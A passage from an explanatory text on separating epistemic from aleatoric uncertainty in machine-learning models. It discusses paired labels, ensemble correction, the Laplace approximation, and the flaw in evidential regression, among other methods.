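The second answer must be independent of the first, given the input. Each pair of wind-tunnel readings came from the same ten-second recording, so anything that stayed fixed during the recording affected both. If somebody had mounted the wing at a slightly wrong angle, both readings would shift together and the method would count the shift as epistemic. Counting it that way is reasonable if "the same input" means the same recording, but not if it means setting up the experiment again.

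*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*, by Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024), discusses where repeated answers are available. Several doctors can judge the same X-ray, and a large model that is training a smaller one can answer the same question many times. But a patient's health outcome happens only once, and the same traffic situation rarely recurs exactly. Pairing two similar inputs instead again requires assuming that neighbors behave alike, which is false in world B.

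Ahdritz and colleagues also show that with k answers per input, one can estimate the first k moments of the true probabilities. Two answers are enough to estimate the mean and variance, and so to split uncertainty measured as variance, but measures based on entropy may need more.

The guarantee also requires a calibrated network, so it generally does not hold for unfamiliar inputs or very small data sets. On the photographs, the pair networks of Johnson and colleagues sometimes overfitted and produced negative variances, so the researchers added a penalty for negative values. Foglia and colleagues argue that a high covariance on an unfamiliar input still indicates ignorance, because independent readings have zero covariance under the true distribution. A low covariance on such an input does not guarantee that ignorance is low.

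Checking an existing model doesn't require pairs for the whole training set. For any predicted mean μ(x), the product (y₁ − μ(x))(y₂ − μ(x)) equals (f(x) − μ(x))² on average, because the independent noise in the two readings cancels out. Johnson and colleagues use this product on held-out pairs to correct a classifier's epistemic estimates, without assuming that the classifier is calibrated. The resulting intervals are valid but wide. If the corrected epistemic standard deviation is 0.1, the 95 percent interval for a probability extends about 0.45 to each side.

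In the factory, a few repeated tests would be enough. In world A, the chance that ten parts would each give the same sign on two tests is about 1 in 1,000.

### Correcting an ensemble's estimates with pairs

Pairs can also improve the epistemic estimates of an ensemble. In May 2026, Ciosek, Rafiee and colleagues (2026), in *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration*, proposed a correction for any yes-or-no classifier that outputs a probability and an epistemic variance. It works as follows:

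1. The program adds a little random noise to both outputs. This smooths the relationship that it has to learn.
2. Using labels coded as 0 and 1, it fits one polynomial that predicts y₁ from the noisy outputs and another that predicts the product y₁y₂.
3. The first polynomial gives the corrected probability. The second minus the square of the first gives the corrected epistemic variance.

This works because the average of y₁y₂ over a group of inputs is the average squared true probability. If the labels in the factory are 0 and 1, the average product is 1/4 in world A and 1/2 in world B. Subtracting the squared mean, 1/4, gives the correct epistemic variances, 0 in world A and 1/4 in world B, regardless of the ensemble's original estimates.

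Ciosek and colleagues prove that the remaining calibration error shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of pairs. In a simulation with 20 networks, the correction raised the correlation between their epistemic estimates and the true values from 0.10 to 0.74, and reduced the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.04. But each network had trained on only 24 examples, while the correction used 20,000 pairs. Anybody with that many labels would train a better model first, so the simulation shows that the correction works but doesn't measure how much it would help a good ensemble.

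Another of their simulations shows why the size of the estimates can matter as well as their order. A clinic had to decide which patients to refer, at a cost, to a panel of specialists. The uncorrected estimates ranked the patients correctly but were too small, so once the clinic required the expected benefit to exceed a modest threshold, it stopped referring anyone in the group that would have benefited. The corrected estimates led to nearly the best possible decisions.

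The team also used real judgments about the sentiment of texts on the weather, with 20 votes for each text. The task was to find texts on which two people would disagree. Selecting texts with the corrected estimates yielded 46.4 disagreements per 100 texts selected, compared with 30.9 when only the probability was corrected and 49.8 with perfect knowledge. However, the researchers constructed the classifier's scores so that neither was informative by itself. The result is therefore a demonstration rather than a measure of typical performance.

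### One training run, many networks

The Laplace approximation estimates epistemic uncertainty without paired data or a second training run. It starts from the trained parameters θ̂ and asks how far one could move them before the loss rose noticeably. Where the loss is flat, many values fit the data about equally well, so the parameters are uncertain. Where it is steep, the data determine them closely. The method approximates the Bayesian distribution over the parameters by a Gaussian:

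θ ~ N(θ̂, H⁻¹)

H is the matrix of second derivatives at θ̂ of the total loss, including a term for the prior.

In the earlier example of estimating a constant from ten targets, the second derivative of the total loss is 10 if the prior is flat. The Laplace variance is therefore 1/10, which is correct, whereas the deep ensemble's variance was zero.

The user trains only one network, but each draw of θ is a complete network with its own predicted density, so the same formulas apply as for an ensemble. *Can We Trust Our Models?* (Hoarau, 2026), for example, applies the approximation to the last layer of a classifier and draws 100 versions of it. The Laplace approximation is therefore a way to build an ensemble with little computation, and it does not contradict the claim that one set of parameters is not enough to separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

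The approximation also relies on the prior and the assumed Gaussian shape. Far from the training data, or for an MDN component with almost no responsibility, the data may barely constrain some parameters, so the prior largely determines how much they vary. The approximation considers only networks close to the trained one. Foglia and colleagues group it with Monte Carlo dropout among methods that are easier to compute than deep ensembles but less precise. The approximation also fails in world B, for the same reason as an ensemble of separately trained networks.

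A network can also generate the parameters of another network, in which case it is called a hypernetwork. It takes a random number z as input and outputs a full set of parameters θ, so each z can give a different predictor. This again produces an ensemble, but if training minimizes only the average NLL over z, the best solution is to output the same θ every time. Designers therefore need another source of variation, such as a prior.

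Epinet, one of the methods in the table of image results, feeds a random index into a small added network instead of generating all the parameters. One part of the added network is random and stays fixed during training, and another part learns to correct it. The variation between indexes therefore depends partly on the design of the fixed part. Epinet had a higher calibration error than the ensemble on the original photographs (0.056 against 0.039) but a lower one on the harder version (0.089 against 0.134).

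### Evidential regression

Evidential regression tries to avoid sampling altogether. Amini, Schwarting and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Evidential Regression*, train one network to output a distribution over Gaussians. It has four outputs, μ₀, ν, α and β, which state how plausible each possible mean μ and variance σ² is:

prediction = μ₀

aleatoric variance = β / (α − 1)

epistemic variance = β / (ν(α − 1))

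The epistemic variance is the aleatoric variance divided by ν. The variance of an average of ν noisy measurements has the same form, so ν acts as the number of "virtual" observations behind the prediction. The method is claimed to give both kinds of uncertainty in one pass through the network, without training on unfamiliar examples.

Averaging over all the plausible Gaussians gives a Student t distribution, a bell curve with heavier tails than a Gaussian. The loss is the NLL under this distribution plus a penalty for confident errors, λ|y − μ₀|(2ν + α), where the user chooses λ. On nine standard data sets, the method had the best NLL or statistically tied for the best against dropout and ensembles of five networks. It was also three to four times as fast as the ensembles.

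Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, found a basic flaw. The t distribution depends on β and ν only through the combination β(1 + ν)/ν. Different values of β and ν can therefore give exactly the same density for y and the same NLL, but divide the variance differently. With α = 2, for example:

| ν | β | Aleatoric variance | Epistemic variance | Total variance |
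|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0198 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 1.98 | 0.02 | 2 |

Good NLL scores are therefore no evidence that the split is right. The penalty always pushes ν down unless the prediction is exactly right, so it doesn't use information from the data to resolve the ambiguity. If training continued to the minimum, ν would go to zero everywhere and nearly all the variance would count as epistemic.

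In practice, training stops earlier. Meinert and colleagues repeated one of the original experiments 50 times, using data from the curve y = x³ with noise of standard deviation 3. Large errors early in training push ν down quickly, so its final value depends mostly on how fast the network learned each part of the curve. The epistemic estimate rose outside the training range, as Amini and colleagues had reported, but the aleatoric estimate peaked at about 0.7 instead of 3.

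They conclude that the method is a useful heuristic whose epistemic values are meaningful only relative to one another. They propose using the width of the t distribution, which was close to 3 in their test, as the aleatoric estimate and 1/√ν as the epistemic one. The width is a better estimate because the data do determine it. However, it measures the whole spread of y, so using it would attribute all the variance in world B to noise. The new epistemic estimate is a unitless ratio and still depends on the course of training.

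*Uncertainty Regularized Evidential Regression* (2024), another repair, adds a term to the loss because the gradients nearly vanish for examples with high predicted uncertainty. This may help the network learn from those examples, but the ambiguity between β and ν is a separate problem, and the paper keeps the original formulas for the two uncertainties. The impossibility results of Bengs and colleagues still apply, since each example has only one target. Thus the penalty, the chosen λ and the moment when training stops together determine how evidential regression separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

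### Distance from the training data

One can measure how far an input is from the training examples instead of how much predictions vary. This method usually compares features, the values in a hidden layer, because distances between raw images are a poor measure of similarity. For an MDN, the features could come from the last hidden layer. The mixture would still describe the noise, and a large distance would be a warning that the prediction may be unreliable. This needs only one network and one forward pass.

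The method assumes that epistemic uncertainty is high for distant inputs and low for nearby ones, but neither is always true. Hoarau tested a classifier that measured the distance to the center of each class. Its epistemic estimate was high in all four corners of the input space, although the errors were not high in all of them. In the factory, a new serial number between two familiar ones would look safe in both worlds.

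Training also rewards a network for ignoring details that don't affect the targets it has seen, so an unfamiliar input may end up with features like those of the training data. SNGP reduces this risk by limiting how strongly the layers can distort distances between inputs. It also replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty grows with distance from the data.

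On the photographs, SNGP's predicted epistemic variance was about a tenth of the actual error. When Johnson and colleagues trained an SNGP network on pairs, it had the lowest calibration error of all the methods. Its features were evidently useful, but it needed the paired labels to estimate the size of its errors.

### Checking epistemic estimates without pairs

Hoarau proposed a test in June 2026 that needs only one label per input. It groups inputs for which a classifier's sampled networks make similar predictions, and finds the share r of positive labels in each group. It then compares the average squared distance of the individual predictions from r with the variance of those predictions. If the two are equal, Hoarau calls the model epistemically calibrated.

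On ten yes-or-no tasks made from small photographs, dropout, deep ensembles and the Laplace approximation all had errors of about 0.01 or less. That looks like strong support for their epistemic estimates, but the test does not measure whether the variance is right. If p̄ is the average prediction in a group, then

average squared distance from r = (r − p̄)² + variance of the predictions

Hoarau's proof uses this identity. Subtracting the variance leaves only (r − p̄)², the ordinary calibration error of the average prediction. Suppose half the X-rays in a group are positive. An ensemble whose members all predict 50 percent gets a perfect score, and its estimated uncertainty is entirely aleatoric. An ensemble in which half the members predict 0 percent and the other half predict 100 percent also gets a perfect score, though its estimated uncertainty is entirely epistemic. With a second label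 for each X-ray, the test of Ciosek and colleagues would distinguish the two ensembles.
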